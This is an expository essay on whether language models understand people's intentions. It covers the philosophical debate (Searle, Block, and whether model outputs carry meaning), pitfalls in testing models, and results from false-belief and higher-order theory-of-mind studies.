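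But Block also imagined a hybrid that combined a small store of conversations with tricks like those of the chatbot ELIZA, which is a more realistic worry about language models. A model might have stored answers to well-known stories and use stock phrases for the rest. To rule this out, an investigator would have to vary the messages until stored answers no longer fitted, or examine how the model processes them.

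### Representations that do some work

Someone persuaded by Block may require the model to reach its answer by using an inner representation of what the writer believes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) set a standard of this kind in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They say that a system has implicit beliefs about something if it contains inner units that correspond to the parts of that thing and vary systematically with them. An implicit intention is a connection from such representations to behaviour. A person can have both without being able to put them into words.

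To apply this to "Nice of you to turn up", an investigator could look for an internal state that differs between the annoyed writer and the grateful one, although the message is the same. The investigator could then alter that state and see whether the reply changes accordingly. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the information. If it doesn't, the model may contain the information without using it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when the feature contributes little to what the network does.

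Interpretationists would give such findings less weight. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they hold that an explicit representation is perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argued that running a program, however sophisticated, is not enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, even though that isn't stated in the story.

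Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese, questions about it, and rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. He follows the rules so well that his answers pass for a native speaker's, yet he has no idea what they mean. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer can make it appear to understand language but can't make it actually understand, from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems and must result from biological processes.

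The best-known answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, Searle argues, and he still understands no Chinese. If a defender says that the man now contains two subsystems, Searle answers that the English one knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only which shapes follow which. He adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, a stomach might also count as understanding, because it processes information at some level of description.

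Searle's memorising argument is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. For example, the immune system can distinguish viruses that the person has never heard of. Searle complains that the systems reply assumes what it needs to prove, since the only evidence it offers is that the program gives the right answers. But his own case relies on the man's view of what he understands, and according to the systems reply, the man is not the right one to ask.

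Reading other people's intentions successfully would not help a model meet Searle's standard. He accepts that we would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like us, but says we should stop doing so once we learned that a program explained its behaviour. He requires a machine with causal powers equal to the brain's, and treats whether other materials could have such powers as an empirical question. When critics objected that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, he replied that the issue is what we attribute to them, not how we know they have it.

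### Whether a model's own words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main argument concerns what a model produces. It has two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kinds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless because what words mean depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and models lack the intentions required. To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge that Sita said something false, so her intention must help to fix what "bat" meant. For the second premise, they argue that models learn only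 to predict tokens and can at most have beliefs about how tokens are correlated. Readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, and accept that people can learn true things from it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise partly by claiming that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever sense is meant. This is true only of the first step of processing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that later layers add information from the context, so the encoding of "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these features still concern words, not bats.

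Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but rejects the first premise. A quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says "Rats belong to the family felidae" has said something false and loses the point. A doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child with a school test, but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In both cases the words have a meaning that the speaker did not intend. On Stone and Stojnić's account, words get their meanings from the conventions and history of the language. A chatbot can produce English sentences much as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

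Stone and Stojnić extend this to pronouns, where the case is harder. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares two similar acts. They argue that linguistic rules determine who "him" refers to once the relation between the clauses is settled. But something still has to settle that relation, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

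This dispute leaves open whether a model understands its users. Stone and Stojnić say their view doesn't assume any grasp of the user's mental states. A railway sign can display a meaningful sentence about a delay although it has no information about what passengers want. Conversely, a program that showed a red light for each reproach and a green one for each expression of thanks might be very good at recognising what writers mean, even though it would never produce a sentence.

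The first premise is therefore irrelevant to whether models understand other people. The second is relevant, because a model whose inner states concern only tokens could not represent a writer's belief that a colleague is late. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do say that models cannot interpret other people's communicative intentions, citing Bender and Koller. That claim has to rest on how models work, because a theory of what gives sentences their meaning cannot establish it.

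### Must a model understand as people do?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would give directions to New York University. Sita consults her beliefs about the subway, while the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next. Concluding from this difference alone that the model lacks competence would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

They consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They agree that research has to begin with human abilities, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability includes its biological implementation, no silicon computer can have it and experiments become pointless. They therefore recommend comparing algorithms,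 and revising the account of an ability as researchers learn more about the mechanisms behind it.

This answer works well against someone who insists on human methods. It is weaker against Searle, who allows that other materials might produce a mind and denies only that a program is enough. It also creates a problem, because if researchers may revise what they mean by theory of mind as they go, they need some way to tell when they have begun to describe a different ability.

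### Understanding feelings and having them

Someone who has never been jealous can predict that a jealous husband will look through his wife's phone. Similarly, a model could attribute annoyance, beliefs or desires to a writer without feeling anything itself.

Some authors treat thought and feeling together. Searle mentions consciousness alongside intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things, as something a machine might have if it duplicated the causes at work in the brain. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that language models have beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence, and attributes people's tendency to think otherwise to the intentional stance. Block's discussion gives a reason to consider thought and feeling separately. A perfect actor could show every sign of pain without being in pain, but it is much harder to imagine an unintelligent being that could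 fake intelligence perfectly, so Block had to invent a machine as an example. A reason to doubt that a model can feel annoyed is therefore not enough to doubt that it can recognize annoyance in a person.

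## What a right or wrong answer shows about a model

Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot that someone wrote "Nice of you to turn up" to a colleague who arrived late, and asks whether the writer was annoyed. The right answer, yes, is only weak evidence that the chatbot can understand what the writer meant if it saw the question in training or says yes to most questions. A wrong answer is also weak evidence that it can't, if something else about the test caused the error.

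### Right answers without the ability

Hu and colleagues imagined a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. It passes the mirror test because nobody checks what it does elsewhere. If an experimenter put the dot on a wall, a child who recognised her own reflection would leave her forehead alone, but the robot would still raise its arm. The dot on the wall is a control, a case that resembles the test but calls for a different response.

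Language models can also pass tests for reasons other than understanding. One is contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test items or close copies of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports the criticism that GPT-4 (2023) had probably been trained on the theory-of-mind tasks used in earlier studies. For a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski therefore had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. This prevents a model from reciting a stored answer, but a new story may follow an old plot so closely that the model can still answer correctly by using a learned pattern.

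Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because most developers keep their training data private. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, were able to check two model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, and found that their test stories did not appear in the training data. For other models, researchers look for indirect signs. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions one, a large change in the probability a model assigns to test material when the material is reordered. This suggests that the model was trained on the material in one particular order.

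New items do not prevent what Hu and colleagues call "training away". A company that offers a model only through its own servers can keep updating it, and the updates may include the questions that critics showed it getting wrong. Hu and colleagues compare this to a multiplication program that stores the right product whenever someone catches a mistake, so its score rises without it getting any better at multiplying. They recommend testing models that outsiders can download, because those stay fixed after release, but this excludes many of the chatbots people use.

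A model can answer some test questions correctly without following the story, for instance when the correct option shares more words with the question than the wrong options do. In another example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would show whether the model is relying on that association.

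Guessing also raises scores. A model that can answer half of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 75% right. Researchers therefore compare scores with chance, but a model may beat 50% without understanding if the options themselves hint at the answer. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, checked for this in a study of emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is fine, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Without the question, neither sentence is better. When Pasternak removed the questions and other background, the larger models still scored slightly above chance, so the sentences alone hinted at the answers a little. The models did much better with the background, so these hints could not explain their success.

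### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A model may answer wrongly because of an auxiliary task demand, such as an awkward answer format. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an addition test harder without changing what it tests, whereas word problems also require reading comprehension, even if the sums are no harder.

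Answering questions about language is itself such a demand. A researcher can read off the probabilities that a model assigns to "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask which word is most likely to come next, but then the model must interpret the question and report its prediction as well as make it. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all from 2022 or earlier. The models had to complete sentences, choose between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

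Reading the probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking the model. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from plain word prediction. When Hu and Levy asked for judgements, models that scored above chance did better when the prompt included both sentences of a pair than when it included only one. Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

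Hu and Frank then asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more, as they hurt younger children more. They tested 13 base models from 2023 and 2024, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral families. They compared asking a model a question with measuring its probabilities directly, and having it write an answer with having it choose between fixed ones. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the version with fixed answers, a model succeeded if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

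The gap between the more and less demanding formats was generally larger in smaller models. This pattern was statistically significant for three of the four kinds of task, but not for puzzles like the chair and the coat. It was weak or absent in the Pythia family. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training, and its abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding formats.

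These scores are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison still matters for how models are tested, and newer results complicate it. Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4 (2026), Qwen3 (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) families on 282 pairs of sentences, marking the emphasis in eight ways, such as capitals, bold and italics. Every model scored above chance when he read its probabilities. In the smaller models, this method also gave higher scores than asking which of two sentences was better. In some of the larger ones, asking gave higher scores, by a wide margin in three Gemma 4 models.

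Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise a word without earlier context that calls for it, so they give a low probability to any sentence with a word in capitals, which makes the comparison less reliable. This problem does not arise when a model only has to compare two sentences in the prompt. To test this, he replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write. As he had predicted, accuracy fell more steeply for probabilities than for the forced choice. Probabilities can therefore understate what a model has learned, just as prompts can.

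He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, also doubt that probabilities measure competence, and prefer to look inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024) and Qwen 7B (2023) to separate good sentences from bad ones. It scored 97% on syntax, compared with 56.1% when they prompted the models. They corrected for what such a classifier can achieve with random numbers. But the comparison still favours the classifier, because it had learned from labelled sentences while the prompts contained no examples.

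Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models answer questions about language by consulting their own probabilities. If a model did this, its answers should predict its probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers would. Song and Mahowald concluded that the models do not introspect in this sense, and that researchers should not treat the answers as a measure of what a model knows about language. With closed models, however, researchers may have no alternative to relying on the answers. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI withdrew outsiders' access to arbitrary word probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

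### Unequal conditions and too little computation

People in experiments usually get instructions, practice and attention checks, but according to van Duijn and colleagues, models often get only the bare question. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which this difference mattered. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making a verb agree with a distant subject when one clause sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." The people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts to match this preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

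The people were trained too, so the objection that the examples taught the models the grammar would also apply to them, and a few sentences are little training. The retest removes the original evidence that models were worse than people at processing nested clauses, but it does not show that they process them as people do.

It can be hard to tell whether a demand is auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, such as what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. In 2023, Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly without a tool. People have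 to keep count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. A separate test of counting could help show whether the models failed at analogy or at counting.

The form of a test can also differ between people and models. Psychologists often act out false-belief stories for children with dolls, whereas a model reads a description. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. A child watching the scene will not wonder why nobody tastes the contents of a bag, but a sentence saying that Sam cannot taste them may suggest that taste matters. Hu and colleagues also advise researchers to measure how people do on the same items rather than assume that everyone would answer correctly. When one team gave people altered false-belief stories like the one with the transparent bag, people's scores fell too, though less than the models' scores did.

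Models may also fail because they can do too little computation before they must answer. An ordinary model goes through the same fixed series of steps for each prediction, but a model that may write out its reasoning first can do more computation with each word it writes. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to giving a student pen and paper for a problem she could not solve in her head. The linguist Roni Katzir has argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time and resources are no use to it. He is right that they don't help an ordinary model with a single prediction, but they do help a model that can write out its reasoning first.

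Huginn-0125 (2025), an experimental model, can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. In one test sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The question and the model's parameters stayed the same, so a researcher who allowed only a few repetitions would have wrongly concluded that the model could not solve it.

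Memorised answers can make a model seem less competent than it is, as well as more. Millière and Rathkopf cite a small network that learned a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network kept getting new sums wrong until further training removed the answers it had memorised earlier.

### When a test for people is valid for a model

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand in the ways people do.

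They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant text valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* for which the following holds:

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

This means that a person who answers all these questions correctly cannot be misunderstanding the concept. But the guarantee covers only the interpretations in *F*ₕ, those open to people. The exam is valid for models too if every interpretation open to them is also open to people. Otherwise, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the legend. The mirror-test robot is an extreme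 case. No child touches her forehead because she is following a rule about red dots, so the test's designers did not need to guard against such a rule.

Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL 72B. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even after defining a concept correctly, a model failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example, and it misclassified about 28% of the examples it was given. The paper reports 55% for classification because the researchers double the error rate so that 100% corresponds to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

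*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the researchers tested no people for comparison. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues only looked through the failures and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them. Their reply to the worry about definitions is stronger. When they also required correct answers to several classification questions before crediting a model with the concept, its success on further questions improved only modestly. (The post halves all three error rates to undo the doubling, but the paper's table describes doubling only for classification.)

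A model might misunderstand a concept consistently, like the person with the wrong haiku. To check, the researchers had models produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them separately which it was. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. The rate varied greatly even among models of about the same date, with 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini (2025).

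The formal argument doesn't depend on any of these figures. It shows that a pass on a human test needs separate support before it counts as evidence about a model, but not that the model lacks the ability. This applies to theory of mind as much as to haiku. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of questions about how the characters would act or whether their behaviour was reasonable.

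### The arithmetic of strict scoring

To make guessing harder, researchers sometimes count a problem as solved only if the model answers a whole bundle of related questions correctly. Suppose that each bundle has eight questions, and that a system gets 90% of questions right, with each answer independent of the others. Its chance of passing a bundle is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The same system therefore scores 90% or 43%, depending on the rule.

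| Right answers to single questions | Bundles of eight passed |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing between two options) | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Under the strict rule, a model can almost never succeed by guessing. The rule also magnifies small improvements, so a rise from 90% to 95% on single questions lifts the score on bundles from 43% to 66%. People make slips too, so comparing a model's score on bundles with people's score on single questions would be misleading.

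A model's answers are seldom independent of each other. If it makes eight mistakes on ten bundles of eight questions, it passes 90% of the bundles when all the mistakes fall in one bundle, but only 20% when they fall in eight different ones. When researchers publish scores for both questions and bundles, readers can see whether a model fails completely on a few stories or makes occasional mistakes on most of them.

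### Features of a sound test

The study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues has several features that help with these problems. They used matched controls and items absent from the training data of the OLMo models. Each of 12 stories about a moved object comes in 16 versions. The main character either sees the move or misses it, and the last sentence says either that she "thinks" the object is in a certain place or that she "goes" there to get it. The versions also vary the order in which the story mentions the two places. Earlier researchers had given the same stories to people, who were right in 83% of the false-belief versions, so there is no need to assume that people score perfectly.

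Across 17 open-weight models, the word "thinks" raised accuracy when the character was mistaken and lowered it when she was not. This may be because people tend to write "she thinks" when they doubt that she is right, so the word itself hints at a false belief. Without the controls, a test with only false beliefs and only the word "thinks" would have given the models credit for following the hint.

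These researchers used only one format, comparing the probabilities of two locations. Given Pasternak's results, a sound test should also include direct questions, and it should test the model both with and without reasoning before it answers. How many extra demands a test should make depends on its purpose. Hu and colleagues accept that a developer may want the harshest possible test for a product that could cause emotional or physical harm, whereas a scientist who wants to isolate theory of mind should keep other demands low.

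Using several formats also lets researchers check whether a test measures the ability it is named for. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers who credit models with theory of mind should meet the standards psychologists set for such claims, which include explaining how the ability relates to other abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one such standard, that measures of the same ability should correlate more with each other than with measures of different abilities. If, across many models, scores on false-belief stories correlated as strongly with arithmetic scores as with scores on other theory-of-mind tests, the stories might be measuring general reasoning.

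## Stories about mistaken beliefs: results across models and stages of training

The false-belief task has been the standard test of theory of mind since the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a version for children in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Children who hear the story have to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A 1985 version uses two dolls, Sally and Anne, and many researchers name the task after them.

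The test works only if Maxi is mistaken. If he had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it is, without thinking about Maxi. When he is mistaken, pointing there is wrong, and the child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is.

Psychologists still argue over what young children's failures on these tests mean. Some hold that even infants under two can pass when the task doesn't depend on complex language, while others accept only verbal tests as evidence. This dispute matters less for language models, because a toddler may fail when the story is hard to follow, but that hardly explains a failure by a program that can write fluent stories itself.

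### One story and its controls

In one of the forty tasks in Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. The model completes two sentences in separate runs. The first, "The cat jumps out of the", tests whether the model has followed the events. The second, "John will look for the cat in the", shows where it predicts John will look.

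Three control stories change as little as possible but leave John with a true belief.

| Version of the story | Where the cat is | Where John will look |
|---|---|---|
| John is away when Mark moves the cat | box | basket |
| John watches Mark move the cat | box | box |
| Mark calls John and tells him about the move | box | box |
| Mark only plays with the cat and puts it back | basket | basket |

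A model that always names the cat's real location gets the three controls right and the false-belief story wrong. If it assumes that people in such stories are always mistaken, it gets only the false-belief story right. Naming the place where John left the cat works better, but fails when John watches the move or hears about it. Each version also has a reversed twin with the box and the basket swapped, to catch a model that prefers one of the words. The model must complete two sentences about each of the eight stories, and Kosinski counted a task as solved only if all sixteen completions were correct.

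### Forty new tasks and a letter to the journal

Half of the forty tasks were about moved objects like the cat, and half were about misleading containers. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, so a model should predict that she will tell a friend she has found a bag of chocolate. Kosinski tested eleven models, from GPT-1 (2018) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The oldest and smallest models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75% (90% of the misleading-container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks).

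The controls greatly lowered the older models' scores. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 60% of the tasks before Kosinski added the true-belief stories and 20% afterwards. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%, and both the controls and a revision of the stories contributed to the drop.

Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time. Before the story mentioned where the cat was, the model had John look in the box 61% of the time and in the basket 31%. After John put the cat in the basket, it had him look there about 100% of the time. When Mark moved the cat, the model's prediction of the cat's real location switched to the box, but it still had John look in the basket. At least in this example, GPT-4 therefore tracked where John would look separately from where the cat was as the story went on. It was less reliable in a control in which Sam opened the popcorn bag before reading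 the label. In 11.5% of 1,000 completions, Sam still told her friend that the bag was full of chocolate.

The study is best known for the finding that GPT-4 performed like a six-year-old. The children's scores come from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, which did not use Kosinski's rule that all sixteen answers for a task must be right. Six-year-olds scored by that rule would presumably have done worse, so in this respect the comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage. But the children heard different stories under different conditions, and their attention wanders. The result gives a rough idea of how difficult the tasks were for GPT-4 and should not be read as its mental age.

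Scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98 across the eleven models. Kosinski suggests that both depend on a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs. The correlation is weak evidence for this because the models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and differed in nearly every respect. Scores on arithmetic and French translation would probably have risen together too.

He considers three explanations for the successes: the models remembered similar stories, they used superficial patterns in the wording, or they tracked what the characters believed. He thinks the first two probably explain some answers but are unlikely to explain all of GPT-4's, since the stories were new and the controls had nearly the same wording but different correct answers. He proposes that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

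The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and in July 2025 the journal published a critical letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025). The critics start from Morgan's Canon, a rule in the study of animals that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do, though they admit that the rule may lack justification. They mainly suggest that developers may have trained newer models to solve such tasks, which would explain the sudden jump in scores. They add that the training text and the human ratings both come from people who have a theory of mind, so a model might pass by reproducing patterns in this material.

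The jump is poor evidence of special training because strict scoring exaggerates it. If a model's errors were independent, it would need to complete about 90% of the sentences correctly to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. The point about patterns is harder to answer. Kosinski thinks a model would acquire the ability through exposure to stories about mistaken people, much as children may, while his critics treat that exposure as a rival explanation. Testing whether the model can handle situations unlike the ones it learned from would separate these views. Pang and colleagues therefore ask for tasks with radically different structures, not just new characters and objects. They do not deny that language models could have a theory of mind, but think it premature to conclude from isolated tasks that they do.

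### Beliefs about beliefs

John's belief is about a cat, but people also form beliefs about other people's beliefs. Tom may think that Ruth knows he overslept. Psychologists count the mental states involved, usually starting with the reader's own, so "I think that Tom thinks that Ruth knows" is third-order. Grice's account of meaning requires this kind of nesting. The writer of "Nice of you to turn up" intends the colleague to recognise that she intends him to believe she is annoyed. A reader who works this out is reasoning at the fifth order.

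Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested orders two to six. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work, and twenty true-or-false statements for each. Half of the statements were about what the characters thought or felt, and the other half, of similar length and complexity, were about plain facts. More than 29,000 people in Britain each judged one statement. The paper is from January 2026, but the models it tested date from 2022 (LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM) and 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and GPT-4).

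The table shows the share of statements about mental states that people and the two best models judged correctly.

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

The paper's abstract says that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but its statistical test found no significant difference there. GPT-4's score comes to 52 correct answers out of 56 and the adults' to 46, and the 56 are only fourteen different statements, each presented in four ways. Adults did significantly better than GPT-4 at the fifth order, and the two were level overall.

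The human figures are also higher than a typical person's would be, because Street and colleagues used the answer that most participants gave to each statement, which hides individual mistakes. GPT-4 therefore matched the majority answer of a group of adults, which is more impressive than matching the group's average member.

The poor scores of the other models are harder to interpret. LaMDA called every statement true. PaLM got 59% of the statements about mental states right, but it also got only 60% of the factual statements right, so its low score on mental states isn't evidence either way about its grasp of beliefs. Flan-PaLM, which is the same size and differs only in that Google trained it further to follow instructions, got 94% of the factual statements right. Much of the benefit of the extra training probably came from learning to answer true-or-false questions, so the comparison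 doesn't establish that the training gave Flan-PaLM an ability to handle nested beliefs.

### Forty-one open models

OpenAI has withdrawn some of the models in these studies, so nobody can repeat the tests on them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download, from the Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, released between 2023 and 2025. It used the same 192 passages as Kouwenhoven and colleagues. In one, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out getting snacks or in front of him. The passage stops just before naming the place where David thinks the wine is, or where he goes to get it.

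For each passage, Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two places:

$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{original place})}{P(\text{new place})}$$

A positive *L* means that the model predicts David has the garage in mind. This prediction is correct if he missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

They distinguished between being sensitive to what the character knows and answering correctly. Suppose a model gives "garage" 10% and "fridge" 80% when David saw the move, and 30% and 60% when he didn't. The model is sensitive to his absence, which raises the odds of "garage" against "fridge" from 1:8 to 1:2. But it still gives "fridge" the higher probability when David didn't see the move, so it gets his false belief wrong.

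Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive in this sense, and all fourteen shifted in the right direction. Accuracy averaged 56.4% across all 41 models, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. The 613 human participants reached 82.7%. Each read only one passage, so they could not learn from practice.

Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. At that rate, a model ten times the size of the best one should be about as accurate as people. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect of its own. Size did not reliably predict how well individual models did, and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. When Trott and colleagues added seven larger models, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama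 3 and Llama 3.1, all seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%.

The method of testing doesn't explain the gap either. Instruction-tuned models averaged 62% when asked a question and 59.4% when completing the passage, and the best models did no better when asked a question.

### Can word statistics account for people's answers?

Trott and colleagues also used the models to study people. A reader might expect David to go to the garage because she has worked out what he believes, or only because "garage" is the more likely word after such a passage. A language model estimates how likely the word is. If this estimate predicted people's answers as well as they can be predicted, we would not need to suppose that people use anything beyond the statistics of language.

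The test compares two equations. In simplified form, the fuller one is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{person answers "garage"})}{P(\text{person answers "fridge"})} = a + bL + cK$$

*L* comes from the language model, and *K* is 1 if David missed the move and 0 if he saw it. The researchers estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from people's answers, along with terms for the wording and for the order in which the passage mentioned the places. Then they removed *K* and fitted the equation again. If *L* already included everything about David's knowledge that influences people's answers, removing *K* would make no difference.

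What David knew affected people's answers far more than the word probabilities from any of the 41 models could explain. Leaving his knowledge out of the analysis made the fit much worse in every case. The usual measure of this loss averages about 1 when the omitted term is useless, and here it was between 124 and 195.

The word "thinks", by contrast, biases both people and models towards the original place. Trott and colleagues found that the strength of this bias in people was close to the middle of the range for the models. Both could have learned it from how people use the word, but keeping track of who saw what in a particular story may require more.

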